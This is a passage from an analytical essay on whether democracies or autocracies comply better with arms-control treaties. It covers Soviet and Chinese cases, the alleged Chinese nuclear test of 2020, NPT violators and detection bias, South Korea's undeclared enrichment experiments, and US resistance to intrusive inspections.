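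Military value helps to explain the missile cases. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up its own missiles in exchange for the removal of American ones in West Germany that could reach its territory within minutes. New START's limits were close to what Russia would probably have deployed anyway. By 2007, however, President Vladimir Putin was complaining that the INF Treaty banned Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were free to build. Military value explains the germ weapons and the radar less well. The germ weapons added little to the security of a country with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and a radar at Norilsk could have provided the same early warning legally. The explanation also becomes impossible to test if analysts infer how much a government valued a weapon from the fact that it cheated to get it.

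A third possibility is that the military cheated without telling the politicians. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze suggested this in October 1989, when he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation". He blamed the military and claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to discover the truth.

Koch and colleagues don't believe Shevardnadze, and the record supports them. Two ministries and the government's military-industrial commission had reportedly proposed the radar jointly, the Politburo had approved it, and the foreign minister of the time had known. Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum in 1987 on how to negotiate about it. The germ programme was better hidden inside the government. The top leadership knew about it, but many diplomats who defended Soviet compliance probably did not. The Soviet Union therefore broke one treaty with the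 knowledge of much of its senior elite and another with the knowledge of far fewer people. The Politburo could remove a leader, as Khrushchev's removal had shown, but it did not use that power to enforce treaties.

Koch and colleagues also think that changes in domestic openness affected Soviet and Russian compliance. Gorbachev's glasnost made it harder to keep violating treaties in secret. Violations became less common under Boris Yeltsin, when independent media scrutinised the government, and returned as Putin brought the media under control. This fits the argument for transparency, but Yeltsin's Russia was also poor and on good terms with the United States, so it had less money and less reason to cheat.

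### China's treaties and export promises

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. There is no public evidence that it has since built weapons these treaties forbid, although the United States has questioned in its compliance reports whether China was candid about past chemical and biological work.

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence of its reliability, since international inspectors regularly visit Chinese sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a much easier test because it recognises China as a nuclear power and doesn't limit the size of its arsenal. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its warheads or long-range missiles, so it has been able to expand its nuclear forces quickly without breaking any treaty.

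China's promises about exports have caused more disputes. In the early 1990s it said it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts sales of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over the transfer to Pakistan of technology for China's M-11 missile. China maintained that the M-11 fell outside the guidelines because its advertised range was 280 kilometres. But that was its range with a load heavier than 500 kilograms, and it could fly further with a lighter one. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability. The transfer was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the guidelines, but they were not a binding treaty.

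China came closer to violating a treaty in the mid-1990s, when a state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a component of centrifuges for enriching uranium. The magnets went to a laboratory that admitted no international inspectors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had already joined, restricts nuclear exports to such places. The Clinton administration decided against sanctions after concluding that it could not show that senior Chinese officials had known about the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities. If China's leaders did not know about the sale, the problem was their weak control over the company, which a future treaty partner would have to worry about even if it trusted them.

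China built most of this record under leaders who shared power with other senior party figures. Xi Jinping took over in 2012 and has since abolished the presidency's term limits and removed many senior generals. If personalist rule makes cheating more likely, China's conduct under Jiang Zemin is weaker evidence of how it would behave now.

### The alleged test of June 2020

The most serious recent accusation against China concerns the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty permits "subcritical" experiments, which do not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. China's last acknowledged explosive test was in 1996, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

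On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of explosive. In remarks that Japan Today quotes, DiNanno said the Chinese military had hidden its testing because it knew it was breaking its commitments. He said it had used decoupling, in which the device explodes inside a large underground cavity that absorbs part of the shock, so distant instruments record a much weaker signal.

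Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details later that month. He pointed to a recording from the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan, according to VCDNP (2026), a briefing by a research centre in Vienna. The station is part of the test-ban treaty's own monitoring network (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, had at first said that it detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he said that the station had picked up two very small seismic events, too weak for the network to determine their cause with confidence.

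Other evidence has not settled the question. Satellite images of Lop Nur, China's test site, show new construction and at least one new tunnel. But IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that the images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. As of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the accusation. However, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that it fits what some independent experts had suspected.

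China denies the charge. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of fabricating excuses to resume its own testing. President Trump had threatened the previous October to restart American tests "on an equal basis". China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement in support of China's denial, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). China's point about motive is fair, but the American accusation could still be true.

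Even a proven test would not strictly violate the treaty, because it has never entered into force. China and the United States have both signed it, but neither has ratified it. A secret test would still break China's public promise to stop testing, and arguably also a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It would differ from covert cheating only in that the treaty is not in force. If the accusation is false, China has no easy way to prove that a small explosion never happened.

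Better instruments could help with future disputes. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). By then the United States and China were also talking privately about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

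Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing in October for the United States and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites. Visitors to Lop Nur could probably learn more about current work there than about what happened on one day in 2020. A Chinese refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, because a state that complies may also refuse visits to protect its security (the transparency–security trade-off).

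## What the record of violations shows, and what it misses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best treaty for comparing violations by democracies and autocracies. Nearly every country has joined it, it bars all but five members from building nuclear weapons, and researchers have spent decades identifying members that tried to build them anyway. All the members known to have tried were autocracies. But that finding depends on who was investigating, which countries they were watching, and how much forbidden work counts as a weapons programme.

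### Who cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Miller and Sagan (2009), in *Nuclear power without nuclear proliferation?*, worried that reactors were about to spread to countries less democratic than those that already had them. To show why this might matter, they pointed to the treaty members that had started, or very probably started, a secret nuclear weapons programme. Every one was a non-democracy at the time. They name eight:

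| State | Ratified or joined | How outsiders learned of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Syria | 1969 | Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in 2007 |
| Taiwan | 1970 | American intelligence in the 1970s, and a defector in 1988 |
| Iran | 1970 | An exiled opposition group named secret sites in 2002 |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | Mostly research after the country broke up |
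| South Korea | 1975 | American intelligence in the mid-1970s |
| Libya | 1975 | Libya admitted it in 2003, after the seizure of a cargo of centrifuge parts |
| North Korea | 1985 | Inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in 1992 |

Some of these programmes began before the country joined the treaty. South Korea was already working towards a bomb when it ratified in April 1975, and Libya's programme dates from about 1970. Both governments continued their programmes after joining, which violated the treaty just as much as starting new ones would have.

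In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow counts 16 states that have had an active weapons programme since 1968, excluding the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. Nine of the 16 were treaty members at some point during the programme. Kaplow's data add Romania to Miller and Sagan's eight, and it fits the pattern because it was a communist dictatorship when its programme began.

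Kaplow also estimates the effect of regime type after adjusting for other differences between members, such as wealth, recent wars, alliances and whether a rival had a nuclear programme. The data cover 1968 to 2010, with 4,774 observations, one for each country in each year. Each extra point on the Polity scale is associated with about 42 percent lower odds of having a weapons programme, and the standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 18 to 59 percent. The observations provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they include only a handful of cheats, several of which cheated for many years.

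Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, whose dates for nuclear programmes Kaplow mostly uses, found in 2007 that democracy made no clear difference to whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks later argued that such results hide a difference between personalist and other autocracies. Jo and Gartzke's finding is compatible with Kaplow's because they included states outside the treaty. India and Israel both sought the bomb as democracies, and neither joined the treaty. Democracies may want nuclear weapons about as often as other states do but avoid promising to forgo them.

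### Staying out instead of cheating

Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012) tested this idea in *Disaggregating Noncompliance*. They distinguish abstention, in which a state seeks nuclear weapons outside the treaty, from predation, in which it does so while a member. Their sample is every country with an active weapons programme between 1968 and 2004, so they examine only how states that already wanted the bomb dealt with the treaty.

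States with stronger executive constraints were less likely to choose predation, even after Fuhrmann and Berejikian adjusted for the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Electoral mandates made no apparent difference, so the restraint seems to come from institutions that can block a leader rather than from voters.

A leader whom nobody can block has a good reason to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in bad faith, because membership brings access to civilian nuclear technology and makes other governments less suspicious. A leader constrained by a legislature and courts may refuse to sign because the promise would be harder to evade later. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, answered to a parliament and courts, although most of the population could not vote. It built its bombs outside the treaty and joined only after dismantling them.

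The sample is small, however, and states had other reasons to stay out. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to have them. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan also stayed out, and all three had military governments for much of the period. With so few countries, it is hard to separate the effect of India's parliament from the effects of its other characteristics. The sample also includes only discovered programmes. If a democracy had secretly run a programme inside the treaty, the data would omit it, and the estimated effect of constraints would be too large.

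If the result is right, though, other governments can treat a constrained government's refusal to sign as a warning and trust its signature more than a dictator's.

### Trade, money and votes at the United Nations

Democracies have a less impressive record on economic agreements. Rickard observes that the most frequent violators of World Trade Organization agreements are well-functioning democracies with competitive elections. She also cites Simmons (2000), who found that among countries that joined the International Monetary Fund before 1980, democracies were more likely than other members to break their commitments. Other researchers have found that democracies keep their international commitments better, so the evidence is mixed.

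Democracies also differ a great deal from each other. Rickard counted the complaints governments filed over illegal subsidies and similar favours to particular industries between 1980 and 2003. Her main sample covers 40 highly democratic countries. Those that elect legislators by simple majority, mostly in single-member districts, had about four times as many expected violations as those with proportional representation. A party that has to win particular districts gains more from protecting local industries, such as a steelworks.

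Complaints are an imperfect measure, since governments ignore many breaches and may prefer to pursue rich countries with large markets. But secrecy is a much smaller problem in trade than in arms control. As Kaplow notes, companies that lose business to an illegal trade barrier have a strong incentive to report it. This may help to explain why democracies do no better. If openness improves compliance mainly by making secrets hard to keep, it should make little difference to rules that are already hard to break in secret.

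*Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, by Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, is a more recent attempt to compare regimes across many subjects, but its measure of compliance is problematic. It counts a vote for a United Nations General Assembly resolution on violations of international law as compliance. The paper identifies 188 such resolutions between 1946 and 2023, and its main regressions use 75 resolutions and about 8,500 votes.

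They find that a country is more likely to vote for condemnation the further its government scores above the violator's on an index of features such as the rule of law and democracy. A one-unit difference is associated with a rise in that likelihood of 4.5 percentage points in the simplest version of the analysis and 2.1 points in the strictest. The relationship is strong among democracies but indistinguishable from zero among autocracies, which they take as evidence that democracies care more about their reputations.

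A state can easily condemn others' violations, however, while breaking its own promises. The Soviet Union regularly voted to condemn apartheid South Africa while running a germ-weapons programme. Some of the coding of violators is also doubtful. Dothan and his co-authors list Argentina as the violator in a 1965 resolution on the Falkland Islands that only invited Argentina and Britain to negotiate. Their results may reflect diplomatic sympathies, but they are little help in predicting who will cheat on arms control.

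In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, a 2025 conference paper, Schmid asks officials what they would prefer, which avoids the problem of finding violations. The survey experiment covers 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, some democratic and some not. Each official considers hypothetical treaties that vary in subject, values, means of enforcement, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply.

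Schmid expects bureaucrats in democracies to favour compliance more than those in autocracies, above all for treaties on social and political reform. Schmid also expects the gap to narrow when a treaty is mainly technical, protects states' autonomy, or has the support of most other autocracies. These are predictions, and the abstract gives no results. Arms control may fall in between, since counting missiles is technical but admitting inspectors limits autonomy. Schmid's survey would also be more useful for studying ordinary implementation than secret weapons, which few bureaucrats would know of.

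### How hidden violations distort the count

Suppose there are 20 open states and 20 closed ones, and four in each group cheat. Outsiders discover 90 percent of the cheats in open states but only 50 percent of those in closed states. On average, the record will contain 3.6 open cheats and 2 closed ones. Taken at face value, it suggests that 18 percent of open states cheat and 10 percent of closed states do, when the true rate is 20 percent for both. This detection bias makes democracies look worse in comparison with closed states than they are.

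The real nuclear record shows the opposite pattern, with no democracies on the list of treaty cheats. If four open states had cheated, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that all four stayed hidden would be one in 10,000. So closed states' greater secrecy can't explain why the list has no democracies. If anything, it suggests that the list is missing some autocracies.

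But governments also discover weapons programmes with spies and satellites, which they point mostly at their enemies. Suppose instead that the open states are friends of the countries with the best intelligence services, and the closed states are adversaries. An open state that cheats has a 30 percent chance of exposure at home and a 10 percent chance of discovery by foreign intelligence, which gives a 37 percent chance of discovery by at least one of these routes. A closed state that cheats has no free press to expose it, but it has a 60 percent chance of discovery by foreign intelligence. Suppose also that foreign governments dismiss half of what they find in friendly states as harmless research.

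Four open cheats would then add an average of only 0.74 cases to the record, compared with 2.4 for four closed cheats. There would be a 44 percent chance that no open state appeared on the record, even though open and closed states cheated equally often. These figures are made up, but they show that the lack of democratic cases is strong evidence only if outsiders are reasonably likely to catch a friendly democracy and to call what they find a violation.

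The number of democracies with a reason to cheat also matters. Most of the rich democracies that could have built a bomb had an American promise of protection, and others had no enemy that seemed likely to invade. If a fifth of states with a serious motive cheat, a group of 20 democracies with that motive would have about a 1 percent chance of producing no cheats. A group of ten would have about an 11 percent chance, so finding no cheats among them would not be very surprising.

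Japan came close enough to seeking nuclear weapons to count as a state with a motive. China tested a bomb in 1964, and according to Kaplow, secret Japanese commissions studied nuclear options into the early 1970s. Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others might push Japan to seek its own weapons. Japan decided that it was safer under American protection and ratified the treaty in 1976. It reconsidered the question in 1994 and 1995 and reached the same conclusion.

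American protection can't be the whole explanation, though, because South Korea and Taiwan had it too. In Kaplow's regressions, members with a nuclear-armed ally were more likely to have a weapons programme, although the estimate is imprecise. Both countries had reason to doubt American protection in the 1970s, as the United States left Vietnam and improved relations with China. Japan might have had similar doubts, but it didn't start a programme.

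### What intelligence agencies see

In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies were too suspicious of friendly democracies. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct. Accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960 (*Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*). Miller argues that analysts learned from their early failures.

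Most of those early failures were false alarms. The analysts wrongly predicted that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would go nuclear, at least twice in each case. All seven were democracies, and all but Sweden were American allies. The agencies failed to detect Israel's actual programme in time, and an official review in January 1961 examined why.

Miller also checked whether some kinds of country were easier to assess. Across 187 assessments, the analysts were no more accurate about strong democracies than about other states. But they were about 25 percentage points less likely to miss an adversary's nuclear ambitions than those of a country that was neither ally nor adversary. This may be because spies watch enemies more closely, but most of the adversaries were Soviet allies in Eastern Europe with no weapons programme at the time, so there were few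 nuclear ambitions to miss.

These assessments also predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when a state that wanted the bomb had less to hide. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes over the whole Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the German estimates were wrong about half the time.

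An agency with an accuracy rate of 90 percent may catch far fewer than 90 percent of cheats. If five countries in 100 have a secret programme, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95 percent of the time and catch none of them. The direction of the errors is more informative. Bollfrass found ten underestimates for every overestimate since the 1960s, so when agencies erred, they usually thought a programme was less advanced than it was. The list of known violators is therefore probably too short.

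Two of his other findings are relevant to which violators the record misses. Agencies did worse on large, complex programmes and on countries with nuclear power stations. Many of those countries are rich democracies, so a small military project inside the Japanese or West German nuclear industry could have been quite hard to spot. But agencies did better where international inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts at declared sites make secret work harder to hide.

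The treaty requires inspections in every member except the five nuclear powers, but many members were slow to agree to them. Kaplow found that only 55 percent had the required agreement in force in 1995, and 87 percent in 2010. The record is therefore less reliable for the earlier years.

Bollfrass says that analysts also looked at which restrictions a government rejected for clues to the options it wanted to keep, rather than naively believing promises to do without nuclear weapons. If Fuhrmann and Berejikian are right, this method should work especially well for democracies.

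Kaplow tried to account for secrecy by assuming that some states were unaware of other countries' programmes for the first five years. One test applied this assumption to states without a nuclear-armed ally, and another to states with below-average incomes. His main finding held in both, but the tests only change who knew about the programmes in the data, which leave out any that nobody has discovered.

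### When governments keep quiet about what they know

Sometimes a government discovers another country's nuclear programme and helps to hide it. In 1969 American officials concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. That summer Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons, and the United States would probably stop pressing it to give them up.

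Kissinger worried that Arab governments might respond by asking for Soviet nuclear protection or trying to build their own bombs, and that countries further away might decide the new treaty was failing. Kaplow's main finding suggests this fear was reasonable. He found that members were more likely to have a weapons programme when the number of violators had risen over the previous three years. For a state already at high risk of cheating, a change from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one went with a rise of about 25 percentage points in that likelihood.

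The United States also held back what it knew about programmes in India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. American officials tended to do this when they doubted they could stop a programme and expected other states to follow its example. When they thought pressure would work, they shared what they knew. In the mid-1970s they quietly warned South Korea's potential suppliers and leaked information about its plans to newspapers, although it was an ally. They also publicised the programmes in Argentina and Brazil, even though they didn't expect to stop them, because few other countries seemed likely to respond.

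This selective publicity probably doesn't explain the lack of democracies among the treaty's violators. Of the five states the United States shielded, India and Israel were democracies, but neither had joined the treaty. Iraq was a member but a dictatorship. All five programmes eventually became public. The United States could protect a democracy inside the treaty for the same reasons, but no such case has emerged from the archives so far.

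### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea is the hardest country to classify. Park Chung-hee's dictatorship ran a nuclear programme in the 1970s and suspended it in December 1976 under American pressure. But South Korean scientists later did other nuclear work that the country failed to report, some of it after South Korea became a democracy.

A safeguards agreement in force since November 1975 required South Korea to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' nuclear sites. In 1982, under another military ruler, scientists separated a little plutonium from 2.5 kilograms of irradiated uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. NTI's *South Korea Nuclear Overview* gives the amount of plutonium as 0.3 grams. The science ministry later said that a small group had wanted to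 study plutonium's chemistry.

South Korea also produced 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s. The metal can be a step towards making bomb material, though it is not bomb material itself. Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research* reports that part of the uranium processing in that decade took place at three sites South Korea had not declared.

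The episode hardest to reconcile with the claim that democracies don't cheat took place in South Korea in January and February 2000, when the country had been holding free presidential elections for more than a decade. Four or five researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory in Daejeon, used lasers to enrich uranium in three experiments. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* explains that the equipment was originally meant to separate forms of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

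The experiments yielded only 0.2 grams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent, but some reached 77 percent, according to The Japan Times' *IAEA raps South Korea over secret nuclear research*. Bomb designers usually want about 90 percent. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need, as a rough threshold for a first weapon, and the researchers had produced about a millionth of that. Still, they had shown that the method could enrich uranium to nearly the level bomb designers want.

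The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that the South Korean government disclosed the work on 23 August 2004. No newspaper or whistleblower had exposed it. That February, South Korea had brought into force an Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that required it to declare more of its nuclear research. The institute told the science ministry about the enrichment only in late June, as officials were preparing the first declaration. The Nautilus Institute suggests that the laboratory thought it could conceal the experiments because the quantity was so small. The government told the IAEA that the researchers had acted without its knowledge.

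If that is true, the government reported a violation by its own laboratory about two months after learning of it, which is to its credit. It behaved worse over the plutonium. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* reports that inspectors had found plutonium particles and asked about them repeatedly, but South Korea did not admit to the 1982 experiment until March 2003. It also refused requests to take samples at some of its nuclear facilities. The IAEA began taking samples of this kind only in the 1990s, so the governments that evaded its questions were elected ones, hiding an old violation by a dictatorship.

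The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the failure to report "a matter of serious concern". In his report that November, he gave more detail on activities going back over 20 years but found no indication of recent work, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004). On 26 November the IAEA's board agreed that the failure was serious (*IAEA*, 2004), but it did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Japan Times Weekly's *South Korea* (2004) described the criticism as relatively mild. ElBaradei said that delegates were seriously concerned but had noted the country's "active cooperation".

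Critics thought South Korea was treated leniently because of its friends. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls the outcome "a free pass" and says that South Korean officials had pressed ElBaradei not to mention the enrichment in his report. The nuclear analyst David Albright concluded from the near-bomb-grade uranium that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons". By contrast, the board referred Iran, which had also failed to report nuclear work, to the Security Council in February 2006.

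The difference in scale largely justifies this. Iran had hidden its activities for about 18 years, and they included the construction of a large enrichment plant. According to The Irish Times, diplomats said that the United States wanted the Security Council to take up the South Korean case as a precedent for Iran, even though it was South Korea's biggest ally. Egypt, an autocracy on good terms with the United States, was also treated mildly. In 2005 the IAEA found that Egypt had failed to report small experiments of its own, and the board didn't refer it either.

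Whether South Korea spoils the democracies' clean record depends on whether one counts all safeguards breaches or only secret weapons programmes. The 2000 experiments clearly broke its safeguards agreement, and the researchers or their managers hid them. But there is no good evidence that the government knew, or that anyone planned to build a bomb. Albright's inference is possible, but the curiosity of scientists with suitable equipment is enough to explain 0.2 grams. So it makes sense to leave the experiments off a list of secret weapons programmes, as Miller and Sagan do. Kaplow likewise excludes breaches of the inspection rules that fall short of a weapons programme.

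A list of all undeclared nuclear work would have to include democratic South Korea, both for the enrichment and for its evasive answers about the plutonium. It would also include Egypt and other autocracies with minor breaches, and democracies might still have the better record. But the claim that "no democracy has ever done it" would no longer be true. The claim is also false for arms control in general, since Weimar Germany was a democracy when it secretly rearmed.

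## How democracies resist inspection to protect companies and military secrets

Elected governments in South Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at some nuclear sites. The United States has often demanded stricter inspections than its rivals wanted, but has also backed away from them when inspectors might visit its own laboratories and factories. In the cases below, American officials mostly wanted to protect things they could lawfully keep secret, such as spying equipment, germ defences and companies' trade secrets.

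Private companies make it harder for democracies to accept inspections. The Soviet government owned its factories and could order the managers to let inspectors in. An American company is constitutionally protected against unreasonable searches and can lobby the senators who approve treaties. The courts and property rights that are supposed to make democracies reliable partners can therefore also keep inspectors out.

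### The retreat of 1987

On 12 March 1987 American negotiators proposed very strict inspections for the INF Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, each side would station about 200 people at the other's missile sites and could send inspectors at short notice to any other place it suspected. Even the CIA's headquarters was open to inspection in principle, though an official expected both sides to show restraint. In the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987), another official said that refusing an inspection would itself violate the treaty.

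The Soviet Union had refused such inspections in earlier talks, and few American officials expected it to accept the whole package now. But in April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive inspections than the United States was prepared to accept, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington.

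American agencies now had to think seriously about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and in late August the United States sharply cut back its demand for inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy opposed short-notice inspections where visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a missile plant owned by Martin Marietta "drove our people up the wall".

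Under the American proposal for the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory, and the US government would have had to let Soviet inspectors in. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), an oral history, that a White House colleague called this the "Fruit Loops problem".

The administration also had a better reason to retreat. The earlier plan let each side keep 100 warheads, but in July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide. A total ban makes a hidden force harder to maintain because the factories and bases that support it have to close too. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that this mattered less than the objections from intelligence agencies and allies. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history, *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), acknowledges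 that the government weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property.

Glitman doubted that the Soviet Union would have kept its side of such a bargain, and thought it was trying to score propaganda points. His doubt is reasonable, because inspectors with a right to search any suspected site could have asked to enter a Soviet germ-weapons plant. The documents show that Gorbachev made the offer, but not that his military would have honoured it, and because the Americans retreated, the offer was never tested.

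A government spokesman in Moscow welcomed the change, and the two countries signed the treaty that December. But the deputy director of the CIA told senators that the agreed inspections could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no possibility of refusal, would come close to guaranteeing this (CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*).

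### Managed access

Governments can sometimes protect their secrets through managed access, in which inspectors enter a site but the host limits what they see. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted methods. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical tests to showing whether listed chemicals are present, and it may limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions in some other way. If a company covers a control panel, for example, it might offer production records instead.

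Limiting inspectors' access works best when they need to know only one or two things. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The first stages of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from the outside. The inspectors took an image of every missile canister that left the factory, and they could also open eight canisters a year and measure the stage inside. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a Utah plant owned by the American company Hercules.

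Managed access also seems to have worked in the chemical industry. American companies had worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. But in September 2000, Donald Mahley, the American negotiator on chemical and biological weapons, told Congress that experience had shown confidential information could be adequately protected. In *Allergic Reaction*, the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg cites this testimony against Mahley's later position on germ weapons.

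Biological sites are harder to inspect than nuclear or chemical ones. Brown (2021), in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of slides from the US Commerce Department, explains that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites can count critical materials, but counting bacteria is of little use because a single cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes. Inspectors would also want to see the layout of a production line, which may be a trade secret.

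Brown describes an American trial of managed access at a government-owned biological facility. The visitors learned only limited commercial information. But they became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though their hosts offered other ways to answer their questions. Brown's slides conclude that it is "almost impossible" to demonstrate that a facility does no weapons work.

Other countries reported better results. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits during the negotiations on inspections for germ weapons, half of which involved foreign observers or more than one country. The governments running the trials concluded each time that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect confidential information. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a visit can make a violation less likely without proving that there is none. The governments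 also had positions to defend, and American allies that wanted inspections ran most of the trials.

### The president's power to refuse

Managed access did not satisfy the US Congress. Rosenberg notes that President George H. W. Bush had insisted during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention that inspections should be possible "anytime, anywhere". The treaty lets any member that suspects a violation request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host can manage access but cannot refuse the inspection.

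The law Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology while Congress was still considering the provision, points out that it directly contradicts the duty to accept challenge inspections. The treaty makes no exception for inspections that a president considers too risky.

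The law also bans inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. A foreign laboratory might learn a company's formula from a sample, but other treaty members have less reason to trust an analysis that must be done in the United States. Inspectors may not look at a company's research, patent or pricing data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team.

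If the owner of a private site refuses a challenge inspection, another provision requires the government to show a judge probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring before the inspection can go ahead. This safeguard is ordinary in criminal cases, but here it means that a foreign government may need evidence of a violation to get the inspection that would supply it.

It is hard to say how much the law has reduced confidence. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so no president had to decide whether to block one. But other members cannot count on being able to inspect a suspicious American site, and a government that wanted to keep inspectors out of its own sites could cite the American law.

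### The rejected biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating an additional protocol to provide some. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise. Members would declare the laboratories and factories most useful for making germ weapons. Inspectors would visit randomly selected sites from these declarations and could make other visits to clear up questions about a declaration. Evidence of a violation could lead to a full investigation.

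American drug companies objected to part of this plan. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 article by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, sets out what industry experts and members of the Federation of American Scientists agreed on. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but opposed visits that required no evidence of wrongdoing because it thought the risk to trade secrets and company reputations outweighed the visits' value. The industry experts and the Federation members both wanted managed access during every visit, with the site's manager, rather than the government, deciding what inspectors could see.

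A single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and American lawmakers recognised in a 1999 law that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The State Department's poor handling of a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, under a separate agreement, had also made the industry warier. Companies also doubted that visits would catch anyone. Industry officials told the trade reporter Lisa Seachrist that a plant with advance notice could remove the evidence by flushing its equipment with bleach.

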